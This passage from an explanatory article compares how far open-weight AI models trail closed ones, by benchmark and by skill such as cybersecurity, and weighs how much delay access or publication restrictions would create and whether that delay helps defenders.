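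Özcan and colleagues cited a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI that put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. The gap has since narrowed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores as of 3 December 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

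The gap varies by skill. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a longer delay for cybersecurity, the ability that had worried the Commerce Department when it wrote to Anthropic. Benchmarks also leave out qualities that matter to users, such as reliability over long tasks, so models with equal scores may not be equally useful.

These estimates indicate roughly how much delay different restrictions could cause. If a government kept a leading closed model from foreigners, those foreigners could expect an open model with similar general scores about three months later, provided developers kept publishing at the same pace. If Americans lost access to Chinese open-weight models, switching to the best American alternative would set them back about another three months. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, the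 first delay would grow, but the second would shrink because the Chinese models still available would have a smaller lead over American ones.

Whether a delay of a few months justifies a restriction depends on how people use the time. A software company with early access to a model can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar, so six months could prevent real damage. The same delay helps much less against a danger that defenders cannot fix in that time. The restriction also has to last until a substitute model is available, and Meta's limits on LLaMA held for a week.
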